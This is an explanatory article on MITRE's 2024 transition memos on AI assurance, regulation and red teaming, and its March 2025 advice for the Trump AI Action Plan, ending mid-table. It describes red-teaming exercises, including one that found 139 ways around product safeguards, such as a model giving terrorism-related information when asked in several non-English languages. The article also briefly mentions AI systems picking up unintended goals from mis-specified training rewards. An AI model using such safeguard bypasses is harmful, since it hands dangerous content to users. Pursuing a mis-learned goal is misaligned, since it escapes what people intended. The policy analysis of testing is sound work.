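# MITRE's AI Recommendations for the 2024–2025 Presidential Transition

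## MITRE and its memos for the incoming administration

MITRE is an American non-profit company that runs research centers for the federal government. During 2024 it published a series of short papers, most of them headed "Presidential Transition: Priority Topic Memo", with advice for the winner of that November's presidential election. Two of these memos, both from July 2024, are entirely about artificial intelligence. In them MITRE urged the next president to make testing AI systems a routine part of government and to write rules that would also cover private developers. Donald Trump won the election, revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day in office, and called for a new plan. MITRE submitted its advice again in March 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan that July.

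### What MITRE is and who pays for it

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, does long-term technical work for government agencies under outside management. According to MITRE's *Powering Government Innovation* (2025), MITRE runs six of the country's 42 FFRDCs. A December fact sheet from MITRE (2025) gives the same number. One of the six works for the Department of Defense and another for the Federal Aviation Administration. A third serves the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce as co-sponsors.

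MITRE is not allowed to lobby. It calls its policy advice objective because it sells no products, has no owners or shareholders, and does not compete with industry.

The agencies MITRE advises are also its customers. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398758* (2026), a copy of federal audit data, shows that MITRE spent $2.27 billion of federal money in 2025. The Department of Defense accounted for $1.30 billion of that and classified projects for another $197 million. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose work on AI risk appears throughout MITRE's advice, accounted for about $30 million.

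This income depends on the administration in office. On 3 April 2025, three weeks after MITRE sent the Trump White House its ideas for an AI plan, *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts* (JoJack, 2025) reported that the company expected to cut 442 jobs in Virginia because the administration had cut its contracts. The trade publication Washington Technology put MITRE's revenue at $2.02 billion in its *2025 Top 100* (2025) and $1.79 billion in its *2026 Top 100* (2026). MITRE had reserves to fall back on. Its tax return for 2024 (2025) lists net assets of $817 million at the end of that year.

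### The Center for Data-Driven Policy

The memos come from MITRE's policy arm, the Center for Data-Driven Policy, which the company launched in September 2020. GovConWire reported at the time that Jason Providakes, then MITRE's chief executive, wanted research on outcomes to play a larger part in policymaking. One of the center's first publications was a paper on fairness in AI. The center draws on specialists from across the company, and the transition memos on AI name no individual authors. MITRE's web page for *Assuring AI Security and Safety through AI Regulation*, the broader of the two memos, credits "a cross-MITRE team". The center also responds to agencies' requests for public comment, as it did in March 2025 with MITRE's submission on the AI Action Plan.

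MITRE said on its *2024 Presidential Transition* page that it sent its papers through what it called the federal transition network. The network included the White House, the transition coordinator at the General Services Administration (the agency that helps incoming administrations set up), several nonpartisan "good government" groups and the transition teams of both parties.

### The memos and their dates

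The series opened in April 2024 with MITRE's *Stepping Into the White House* (2024), a guide for new presidential staff, and ran until at least December, the date of MITRE's *Rebooting America's Deterrence Approach* (2024). Seven of MITRE's 2024 transition papers bear on AI:

- June 2024: *Don't Trust but Verify*, on cyber defense, with a short warning that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses.
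- July 2024: *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*, nine recommendations on rules and oversight.
- July 2024: *AI Red Teaming*, four recommendations on testing AI systems by thinking and acting as an attacker would.
- August 2024: *Delivering the Future*, on science policy and competition with China, with AI among the priority technologies.
- September 2024: *Overcoming Identity Threats*, on identity theft and deepfakes.
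- October 2024: *Autonomous Systems and Counter-Autonomy*, on drones and other uncrewed machines.
- November 2024: *Toward Resiliency in U.S. Critical Supply Chains*, with one recommendation on using AI to model supply chains.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the memo on AI regulation to 3 July, four months before the election, when Joe Biden was still the Democrats' candidate.

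The September paper records what volunteers said at workshops during the Federal Identity Forum in June 2024, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent MITRE's formal views. The October memo is only partly about AI. It defines an autonomous system as a physical platform that can make informed decisions and act on them at a level comparable to a human operator. This definition includes self-driving trucks and armed drones but excludes AI agents that work only in software.

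MITRE appears to have published no further memo devoted to AI after the election. A later version of its *Presidential Transition* page keeps the AI heading and adds one for defense and intelligence papers. The closest thing to a post-election AI memo is a special edition for the transition, issued in January 2025, which reprinted older papers from MITRE's *Intelligence After Next* series because MITRE considered them as relevant as when they first came out.

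In *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, one of the reissued papers, Convery (2025) argued that hypersonic missiles leave commanders so little time that machines will have to take over parts of collecting and analyzing intelligence. He cited a 2020 Army trial in which AI cut the time from detecting a target to being ready to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with a human still approving the shot. He saw trust as the obstacle, because analysts learn to question every assumption and commanders dislike acting on a judgment that no person has reviewed. He proposed running the machines beside human analysts in peacetime, on progressively harder tasks, until the comparisons show that the machines are reliable. He also wanted regular checks that nobody had tampered with the algorithms or their training data. Convery wrote the paper in March 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the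 reprint is weak evidence of what MITRE thought a president should do about AI in 2025.

MITRE has no shareholders, but it runs FFRDCs, so it has an institutional stake in some of what it proposed across the series. In June 2024 it suggested that the government might create a new FFRDC for critical infrastructure. In August it asked for a White House council on competitiveness in science and technology, whose tasks would include bringing the existing FFRDCs together. Both proposals may still be good ideas.

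### How the memos are built

The two AI memos and the October memo on autonomous systems share the same structure. Each opens with a "case for action" that explains why the subject is urgent, then describes the main difficulties and gives numbered recommendations. A final section, "Implementation Considerations", groups the work into steps for the first 100 days, the first six months and the first year, plus ongoing tasks. Each memo is a few pages long, and the one on AI regulation is five.

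The October memo is the clearest example of how MITRE turns recommendations into tasks. MITRE recommended that the government prioritize research on autonomy. In the first 100 days, the government would set up a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body, to write and maintain a national research strategy. MITRE also recommended using autonomous machines where the government is short of people, such as in air traffic control and border patrol. To that end, the president's budget office would send agencies a memorandum telling them to pick their most useful cases and plan for them. By six months, Pentagon offices named in the memo would be working on a strategy for using autonomous systems in combat and defending against them. Within the year, two parts of the Justice Department would begin drafting a legal framework for police use of these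 systems.

The plans elsewhere in the series are looser. The April guide and the supply chain memo have no timetable. The June and August memos set deadlines within the recommendations themselves, some as short as 30 days. The memo on AI regulation has the full timetable, but several of its early steps are weak commitments. For instance, in the first 100 days the administration would "begin the process of issuing directives" on AI assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system operates with acceptable risk throughout its life.

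Most of the steps in the AI memos need only the president's signature or an order to an agency, which suits papers addressed to transition teams. Funding is the exception, and neither memo gives a figure for it. In one, MITRE listed more federal funding for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) among the tasks for the first year. In an endnote to the other, it said only that the administration already knew that AI security needs resources. Seven months earlier, however, MITRE had told the budget office that people working on AI in government were probably underestimating what proper assurance would take.

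### Federal AI policy in mid-2024

The July memos built on an existing structure. Its oldest part was the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary framework for companies and agencies that NIST published in January 2023. It divides the handling of AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible and under what policies. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST kept the framework general enough for any industry, so each user has to work out what the functions require in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a power plant. MITRE described this as a significant challenge and wanted its own assurance process to build on the framework.

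On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In it, he required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government and told NIST to write guidelines for AI red teaming. He also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to set rules for the government's own use of AI.

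OMB issued those rules as memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. Agencies had to name a chief AI officer. If an AI system could affect people's rights or safety, they also had to follow minimum practices, such as testing the system in realistic conditions and assessing its impact. An agency that had not done so by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

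MITRE had largely welcomed this structure. In a reply of 5 December to OMB's draft of the memorandum, MITRE (2023) wrote that the order would help considerably to make AI systems more trustworthy and secure. It liked the division of labor. A single central regulator would have made decisions without knowing each agency's circumstances, while leaving everything to the agencies would have meant duplicated expertise and uneven results. Its complaints were practical:

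- OMB wanted chief AI officers in large agencies to hold senior executive rank from the start. MITRE thought that few people had both the rank and the knowledge, and proposed making the requirement a goal for later.
- The draft let agencies use existing boards to oversee AI, but insisted that the chief AI officer serve as vice-chair, which in many cases would have ruled those boards out.
- The White House talked so much about risk that agencies might not feel encouraged to use AI at all.

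In its reply, MITRE also warned that the work of connecting White House policymakers with the agencies that carry out their policies might suffer once a new administration arrived. It offered OMB several ways to protect this work, including a coordination office, a center of excellence and an FFRDC.

Much of the July memo on regulation grew out of this December 2023 reply. The memo's first recommendation, to bridge the gap between policymakers and agency implementation, and its eighth, to promote "flexibility and adaptability in AI governance", both use phrases from the reply. So although MITRE wrote for whichever candidate won, it started largely from its comments on how to carry out Biden's order well. Its memo on red teaming also cited Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 as the prior executive action on which the next administration should build.

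### What changed in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan, required officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the public for ideas for the plan. In the summary it published with its response, MITRE said the plan was meant to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation.

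The change did not affect all the policies behind MITRE's recommendations equally. The reporting duties on developers of powerful models lost their legal basis immediately. M-24-10 stayed in force until OMB replaced it in April 2025. The NIST framework survived because Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, so it did not depend on Biden's order.

MITRE's timetable fared worse. Under the schedule in the July memos, the president would have signed an order requiring AI systems to keep records that an auditor could follow, and a national center of excellence for AI would have opened, by 20 July 2025, six months after the inauguration. Trump's own deadline for a plan was 22 July.

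## The 2024 case for assurance, red teaming and disclosure

In its memo on red teaming, MITRE predicted that government adoption of AI would be "swift and pervasive" whoever won the election, and warned that it would give hostile states and criminals much more to attack. If so, the government needs justified confidence in each use of AI, not just in the underlying model, before people come to depend on it. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris et al., 2024), the MITRE report behind both July memos, points out that engineers may know the general risks of a general-purpose model without knowing its risks in a particular job.

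The case for testing AI supports using it as well as being cautious about it. Test results give an agency grounds to decide whether to buy a system. Without them, it must either forgo the system or buy it without knowing whether it works. Test results might also reassure the public. Robbins and colleagues cited a MITRE-Harris poll in which only 48 percent of Americans thought AI was safe and secure.

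MITRE described the government's control over what it buys and uses as a tool immediately available to the administration. Purchasing rules would let the president influence private companies, since those that want federal contracts would have to follow the rules.

### The nine recommendations on regulation

Three of the nine recommendations in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* concern how the government organizes itself. MITRE wanted the White House to work with agencies to review its existing committees and, if none was suitable, to create one that included industry. Agencies would set their own AI strategies and choose among several governance structures, subject to minimum standards. A National AI Center of Excellence (NAICE) would coordinate the other recommendations, share lessons among regulators in different sectors and do applied research. MITRE did not specify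 the minimum standards, which would determine how lax an agency could be.

One recommendation would set assurance requirements for each sector and require anyone using AI for consequential work to follow a four-step process and write an AI Assurance Plan. Another would have agencies review and strengthen their plans for critical infrastructure, especially for computer-controlled, safety-critical machinery, because AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. MITRE wanted the government to start ordering these reviews within six months and finish the work within a year, which looks optimistic.

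Two more recommendations concern learning from failures and from adversaries. Organizations would share reports of real incidents through an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), including unintentional ones such as a model's performance drifting over time. For AI science and technology intelligence (AI S&TI), the government would track adversaries' use of AI through research papers and other open sources while continuously red teaming American public and commercial systems.

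MITRE contradicted itself about the AI-ISAC. In this memo it asked the president to promote "the recently established AI-ISAC", but its red-teaming memo from the same month proposed creating one inside the NAICE. A private organization of that name had opened at Kennedy Space Center in December 2023, according to EIN Presswire's *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches* (2023), and its executive director, Sidney Pearl, discussed it on the Redefining CyberSecurity Podcast. MITRE may have wanted a government-backed center to add to this one or replace it, but neither memo makes this clear. The federal version was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

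The last two recommendations would affect the private sector most. One is an executive order that would require AI systems to be auditable, meaning that they keep records someone could later use to determine what a system did and who was responsible. It would also require developers to disclose their training data and the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) their products are built on.

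The audit trail fits MITRE's stated aim of tracking misuse. Disclosing training data serves other purposes, such as checking whether a system learned from records of people similar to those it will serve. MITRE did not say whether developers would disclose this to the government or to the public, or how the order would protect trade secrets. It also did not say whether the rule would cover companies that sell nothing to the government. A president can impose conditions on federal suppliers through their contracts, but an order binding other developers needs a law that authorizes it, and MITRE did not name one.

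The other recommendation concerns AI systems that act with growing independence. MITRE assumed that purpose is "an inherently human quality", so an AI system either gets its goals from human instructions or infers them from human behavior. It warned that people could give AI dangerous tasks and that AI could develop dangerous behavior of its own. MITRE proposed more money for alignment research, a common vocabulary for it, and guidelines like those for research on human subjects. It preferred this to "limiting or regulating advancements toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The law would distinguish legitimate research from malicious use and hold people accountable for harm.

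MITRE also wanted researchers to work in safe environments under rules like biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. An AI version would presumably limit progress by barring a laboratory from some experiments until it had the right safeguards. MITRE did not say what would put a system on a higher level or who would inspect the laboratories. Its premise about purpose is also questionable, because a system can pick up an unintended goal if its training rewards the wrong thing.

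### An invented example: sorting benefit claims

Robbins and colleagues described the four-step process in detail. Suppose a federal agency wants to buy ClaimSort, a hypothetical program that reads disability claims and sorts them into urgent, ordinary and incomplete queues. Staff still decide every claim. MITRE had similar uses in mind when it opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in March 2024, and it named benefits processing among the uses that would need independent assessment (MITRE, 2024).

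1. Discover assurance needs. The agency's program office meets the vendor, the claims staff and people who represent claimants. They write down what ClaimSort is for, which other systems it will work with and how people might misuse it, for example by treating "incomplete" as a refusal. They then set requirements that someone can test, such as "98 percent of claims from terminally ill applicants reach the urgent queue within a day".
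2. Characterize and prioritize risks. The team estimates how likely and how severe each failure would be, and how much risk the agency can tolerate. The agency's mission determines the order. If ClaimSort cannot read a doctor's handwriting, a dying applicant could wait for months, so this risk goes to the top.
3. Evaluate risks. Testers try the components separately, then the whole system, then the system with staff using it, and finally in working conditions. Say they run 10,000 old claims through ClaimSort and find that it misses 9 percent of the urgent ones with handwritten evidence but only 1 percent of the rest.
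4. Manage risks. The agency can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or transfer it. Here it sends every claim with handwritten evidence straight to a person, then tests again to see how much risk remains.

The results go into the AI Assurance Plan, which has 13 parts. Four cover the tasks, the resources, the people responsible and the agency's AI policies. Three describe the system, its requirements and its risks. The other six are procedures for documentation, configuration, changes, problems, monitoring and testing, which are meant to keep the system reliable over its life. The procedure for changes might matter most for ClaimSort, because if the vendor switches to a new model, staff can check in the plan whether they have to repeat the tests. A finished plan does not oblige anyone to accept the system, and claimants' groups could still find the remaining risk too high.

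MITRE tried the process in five quick pilot studies and described one of them in detail. Its engineers were developing a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. They were particularly concerned that the robot would get lost or mistake one patient for another. They redesigned the software so that the robot could mix up patients only if several unlikely failures coincided, and they added an independent check on its position. In a second round they identified 58 risks, and tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants indicated that they had adequately controlled them.

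The pilot is decent evidence that the process can expose problems early enough for engineers to design around them. It provides little evidence of how the plan would work as a living document, because the team drafted the procedures for later stages but didn't use them. MITRE was also testing its own prototype, whereas an agency buying ClaimSort would depend on a vendor with reasons not to disclose the program's faults.

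Robbins and colleagues acknowledged that the field still lacks standards for judging how consequential an AI system is and therefore how much assurance it needs. They compared this with cybersecurity two decades earlier. The gap matters for the memo on regulation because, if a president ordered plans for all consequential systems, each agency would have to decide for itself whether a program like ClaimSort counted.

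### Red teaming before and after purchase

Red teaming is one way to carry out the third step. In its second July memo, MITRE asked the president to require independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before an executive branch agency acquired it, and again during adoption and use. MITRE explained "high-risk" by pointing to the systems affecting people's rights or safety that M-24-10 covered. NIST or another suitable agency would write standards for government and its contractors. Testers would have to look beyond the model, because an attacker can also exploit its suppliers or the people who work with it.

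The testing has to continue because developers update AI systems and attackers find new methods. MITRE wrote that red teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas the testers investigated, but not "safe". Agencies would also keep an AI bill of materials, a record of where a system's models and data came from and how developers trained and used them. If researchers found a flaw in the model underneath ClaimSort, the agency could use this record to check quickly whether it was affected.

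MITRE also wanted the government to publish red-teaming and assurance reports "where appropriate" and to identify outside experts who could test systems independently. It placed these experts under AI S&TI as well, so the term covers rather different work in the two memos.

In the first 100 days, the administration would survey existing expertise and warn contractors about the coming requirements. By six months it would order agencies to begin independent red teaming, and the NAICE would open. Different offices would oversee the work:

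- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies
- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, consulting the Pentagon's chief AI office, for the Department of Defense
- a joint working group of NIST and the Commerce Department for civilian agencies

The AI-ISAC and the NAICE's work on common standards would follow within the year. This order is awkward because agencies would be running tests for months before anyone had settled how to run them.

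### What critics found

In an endnote on current industry practices, MITRE cited a critique of red teaming by Carnegie Mellon University researchers alongside announcements by Microsoft and Google, but did not discuss its findings. The critique, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what testers should report. It concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater".

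The six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied all exposed harmful behavior, but none led a developer to withhold the model. Companies published examples of that behavior in only half the cases, and outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. Testers with 30 to 50 minutes for a task tended to return to harms that were easy to produce and leave harder areas unexplored. The researchers thought that a company's own team would probably never recommend blocking a release, and that outside testers who might do so usually lacked the power to enforce it.

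They relied on what companies had disclosed, so better practice may have gone unreported. They also found that in every case red teaming revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They advised using red teaming alongside other tests and reporting at least the resources spent, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other evaluations took place.

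MITRE's plan partly addresses this criticism. Testing before purchase gives outsiders some of the power they lacked, because the agency can decline to buy. But MITRE did not say what result should stop a purchase, so an agency could commission a red team and buy the system whatever the results.

Later work suggests that thresholds will be hard to write. Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, listed the lessons that Microsoft's red team drew from testing 100 products, including that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking and that the work is never complete. Automated tools can widen the search, but people still have to decide what to look for. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, described judges at one public event who spent a whole weekend evaluating reports by hand, because what counts as a failure is often a matter of opinion.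 Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public events to ask whose interests red teaming protects and who gets to define a problem. A security specialist testing ClaimSort might look for leaked medical records, while a claimant would worry more about a claim going to the wrong queue. MITRE's assurance process brings in users at the first step, but the memo on red teaming does not recommend this.

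### The unpublished NIST exercise

In the fall of 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise that came close to what MITRE had recommended. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. In an online qualifying round connected with a NIST pilot, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice. The organizers drew the final team from the 30 highest scorers. At a security conference that October, the team attacked AI products that four companies had submitted and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for guiding tests.

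The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays Wired's reporting. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of NIST's risk categories proved too vague to use.

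The report on the exercise never came out. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and noted the January 2025 timing. The reason is less certain, but people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under Biden.

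NIST has published some of this work. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) reported on the pilot, which covered seven applications from five organizations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Finding 139 weaknesses at one conference is a good argument for independent testing. The missing report points to a gap in MITRE's third recommendation, on public reports. MITRE asked the administration to publish where appropriate and as much as was feasible, so officials could have withheld this report and still followed the advice. A publication deadline that gave companies time to fix the faults first would have been harder to avoid.

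### MITRE's stake in its own advice

Several of the proposals would have spread MITRE's own work, including the four-step process and ATLAS. ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the methods that attackers use against AI systems, drawn from real attacks and red-team demonstrations. MITRE offered it as a model for a national incident database, and in the memo on red teaming it suggested that the AI security community might unite around standards like ATLAS. MITRE also proposed a network of assurance laboratories "modeled after MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab", which had been open for little more than three months.

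MITRE's web page *AI Assurance* says this lab "sets the gold standard". But *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by MITRE researchers Stanley, Ferguson and Korman, noted that governments, companies and other organizations had produced more than 50 frameworks and 500 reports on AI assurance without arriving at a standard approach. MITRE asked the president to require one of many processes, and its memo did not compare the results with anyone else's.

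MITRE replies that its position protects it from commercial pressure. In its December fact sheet, MITRE (2025) quoted the federal rule that FFRDCs must be "free from organizational conflicts of interest". ATLAS fits this account well, since MITRE gives it away. In October 2024, MITRE (2024) added a service for sharing AI incidents, developed with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers adding the sender's organization to the group that receives the anonymized reports. A privately funded center runs the service, and Sundar (2025) announced that the center would continue this work in 2025.

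The assurance labs are harder to defend this way, since MITRE earns its income by running research centers. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two centers, one on AI in manufacturing and one on AI in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. The award shows that MITRE can gain when the government sets up AI centers, though neither center is the NAICE and the award does not show that MITRE wrote its memos with contracts in mind.

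The complaint also predates the memos. In 2019 Federal News Network reported that a contractors' association, the Professional Services Council, had told the Senate that FFRDCs were winning contracts without competition for work that ordinary companies could do. John Weiler, who ran a separate advisory body on government technology purchases, called MITRE the worst offender. He said MITRE had concluded that no commercial product would meet the needs of an Army intelligence system, and that Palantir then proved otherwise in court. MITRE replied that the Pentagon decides what work to assign it, through a process that the Government Accountability Office had reviewed favorably. The council had an interest in the dispute because its members compete for the same money.

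Independent testing would be useful whoever ran the laboratories, but MITRE's stake gives an agency reason to compare MITRE's process and lab with the alternatives before making either the national model.

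## National strategy and China, and the revised advice of March 2025

MITRE's July memos referred to adversaries in general and never named China, but China was the main subject of *Delivering the Future*, its August 2024 memo on science policy. MITRE argued there that American choices over the next four years would shape the country's security and prosperity for decades. AI came first among the technologies it wanted the government to prioritize, ahead of biotechnology, semiconductors, telecommunications and quantum technology.

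### Evidence on China's position

MITRE wrote that China led the United States in 36 of 44 critical technologies, citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The original report, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), gives 37, with the United States leading in the other seven. It compared countries' shares of the most-cited 10 percent of recent papers on each technology. ASPI's 2026 update put China first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous update. China's three new leads included natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, where the United States had narrowly led.

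These figures describe research, and ASPI warns that they show only where a country may be heading in a technology, not its current level. MITRE left out this warning but balanced the count with a more cautious assessment from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The Project judged that China was well ahead in batteries, commercial drones and parts for 5G networks, that the United States had a slim lead in quantum computing, and that core areas of AI were still contested. The two sources are not fully independent, since the Project helped pay for ASPI's 2023 report, as did the US State Department.

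MITRE thought that China was weaker than the United States at innovation but excelled at adopting technology and producing it on an industrial scale. If that is right, American companies and agencies will have to put inventions to use faster, because better research alone will not be enough. MITRE made faster adoption its main theme in March 2025.

### Competing without copying Beijing

MITRE attributed much of America's strength to its decentralized economy. It wrote that the answer to China was "not to replicate what the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] is doing". But decentralization has drawbacks. Many agencies share the authority and money for research, promising inventions stall before they become products, and Congress appropriates less for research than it authorizes. MITRE therefore wanted more coordination without central command, which it called "American-style industrial policy".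 It recommended a White House council, joint research with allies, less dependence on China, and a larger skilled workforce.

The S&T (science and technology) Competitiveness Council would bring officials together with companies, universities, philanthropies and representatives of congressional committees. The president would announce it within 30 days and have it running within 100. It would align agencies' budgets with shared priorities, coordinate intelligence on technological threats, and run national campaigns with a defined goal, like the Apollo program.

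The White House already had the National Science and Technology Council. Duane Blackburn, a policy analyst at MITRE, said in Nextgov/FCW's *What the next president should do to maintain global tech leadership* that the existing council mainly tries to make the most of the federal government's own work, while the private sector provides about three quarters of American research funding. MITRE had first proposed the new council three years earlier, hoping it would provide the continuity that White House offices lose when their staff turn over. An executive order can't guarantee that continuity, since the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

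MITRE wanted the government to plan research partnerships with allies in which each country pays for a complementary part. It pointed to big international projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It also proposed gradually adding Japan, New Zealand and South Korea to Pillar II of AUKUS, the technology-sharing side of the defense pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

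MITRE proposed that the government reduce dependence on China by encouraging American multinationals to move research teams to friendlier countries such as India. The government would also coordinate chip subsidies with the European Union so that the two did not outbid each other. MITRE also recommended "economic statecraft", the use of trade and investment rules for strategic ends. Within 30 days, the president would tell the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury to give technology more weight in sanctions, export controls and reviews of inbound and outbound investment.

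MITRE said the United States could not meet its need for talent with domestic workers alone. It asked for a task force, again within 30 days, on attracting the best foreign students, vetting them properly and persuading them to stay. It argued partly that a scientist who stays is not helping a competitor. Gaida and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that people with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote a fifth of China's most-cited papers. The figure does not show how many would have stayed abroad if given the chance. At home, MITRE wanted to extend CyberCorps, which trains cybersecurity students for public service, to other fields such as AI.

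The memo contains only one sentence on AI assurance. MITRE recommended that the United States lead on it, given the "competing agendas on AI", but did not explain what leading would involve. In March 2025, MITRE also said the country should lead because American assurance could set a standard for other countries.

MITRE also addressed competition in its October memo on autonomous machines, citing the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as signs that autonomous weapons were spreading and changing warfare. It warned of battles in which expensive defenses face cheap machines, possibly in swarms. It wanted more research on "counter-autonomy", meaning ways to neutralize a hostile machine's decisions and actions, and yearly assessments of where the technology was going. For civilian use, it asked for common rules on self-driving vehicles, including who is liable after a crash.

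### The March 2025 submission

The Trump White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025. MITRE (2025) replied on 13 March with a 15-page response on innovation, adoption, security and the workforce. Much of it rests on a scheme from MITRE's *Partnerships to Accelerate Advancement of Priority S&T* (2023), in which the government chooses its form of support according to how mature a technology is. MITRE called the forms of support "acceleration levers":

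- Stimulate: grants, tax incentives and research challenges for ideas still in basic research, such as computers modeled on the brain.
- Mobilize: hubs and test sites that connect developers with users while a technology is leaving the laboratory.
- Demonstrate: government pilots and shared standards for products that are close to market.
- Engage: tax credits, expert help and industry standards for products that are ready to spread widely.

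One of MITRE's examples is an AI model that predicts whether a drug candidate will work. MITRE placed such models in applied research, so the second lever fits. The government would fund a hub where a start-up could try its prototype with drug companies and learn what regulators expect. The model would be too far along for a basic science grant but not ready for a tax credit for buyers.

The scheme is sensible, but it depends on sorting technologies correctly. MITRE wanted the Action Plan to include an assessment of their maturity but did not say who should do it. MITRE's own sorting was inconsistent, since it listed medical diagnostic tools both among products already well into commercial use and among those that need government demonstrations to reach the market.

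#### Federal Frontier Labs and computing clusters

MITRE's largest new proposal was to create Federal Frontier Labs, which would combine staff and expertise from leading AI companies, government and universities. The labs would work on open science, defense and intelligence, particularly where companies see little profit. Suggested projects included models small enough to run on a drone or sensor, and ways to train a model on private data without collecting it in one place.

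In another response that May, on a national plan for AI research, MITRE (2025) made a better argument for the labs. It reasoned that commercial AI products give the United States no exclusive advantage, since every country can buy them, but that the government's own data might provide one. The labs could use that data to train specialized models for medicine, defense and intelligence. MITRE proposed secure facilities and vetted researchers, but it did not discuss what consent patients or benefit claimants would have to give before their records were used in a model.

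The labs would need computing power. Private companies were already building huge data centers through projects such as Stargate, and MITRE thought the government needed access to similar resources soon. It suggested buying self-contained "pods", each capable of about a billion billion calculations a second, and installing them at existing computing centers within 12 months of approval. Open research would run at Department of Energy laboratories and classified work at national security data centers. Restricted but unclassified work would go to military laboratories, university research centers or FFRDCs. MITRE did not say what the plan would cost.

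MITRE operates FFRDCs and might host some of these clusters. Its *Our Capabilities* describes the company as "advancing Federal Frontier Labs". Agencies would have good reason to compare other hosts before choosing MITRE, as they would with the assurance laboratories it proposed in 2024.

#### Pilots and protection for early adopters

MITRE thought that fear of blame was slowing AI adoption. It proposed legal protection for organizations that adopt AI early after properly assessing the risks. It also proposed pilot projects in areas where companies lack a clear market incentive, such as electricity grids. The government could then hand successful prototypes to industry.

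The protection would change who bears the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an agency tested ClaimSort, the hypothetical program for sorting disability claims, and recorded its reasons for using it, but the program still delayed a dying applicant's claim. The officials might be safe from blame because they had made an informed decision, but MITRE did not say whether the applicant could still get compensation, or from whom. The protection could encourage agencies to test carefully, but only if the law defines how much testing is enough.

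#### Security

MITRE wanted background checks similar to security clearances for people in critical industrial programs, including those who are neither government employees nor contractors. Staff at Federal Frontier Labs would need them too. The government would finish guidelines for the checks in 2025 and apply them across its AI partners by 2026, a tight schedule for a new vetting system.

MITRE objected to export controls based on fixed lists of restricted products. It proposed a "threat-informed" system that would adapt to current intelligence about risks such as model theft, while still giving companies clear and predictable updates. These aims conflict, because rules that follow new intelligence can change with little warning, and MITRE did not explain how to reconcile them.

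It also asked for a national incident response strategy with two parts. After an attack on an American AI system, such as the theft of a model, the priority would be to restore the system and protect intellectual property. After an attack that used AI, for example against a power grid, the priority would be to contain the damage and keep public confidence. Neither part covers AI systems that fail without being attacked. In July 2024, MITRE had wanted the AI-ISAC to cover such failures too.

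### What MITRE dropped and what it kept

The March submission omits several of the main proposals from July 2024. The table compares them with MITRE's March and May responses, both sent to the Trump White House.

| Proposal | July 2024 | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Center of Excellence (NAICE) | Create it | Absent | Absent |
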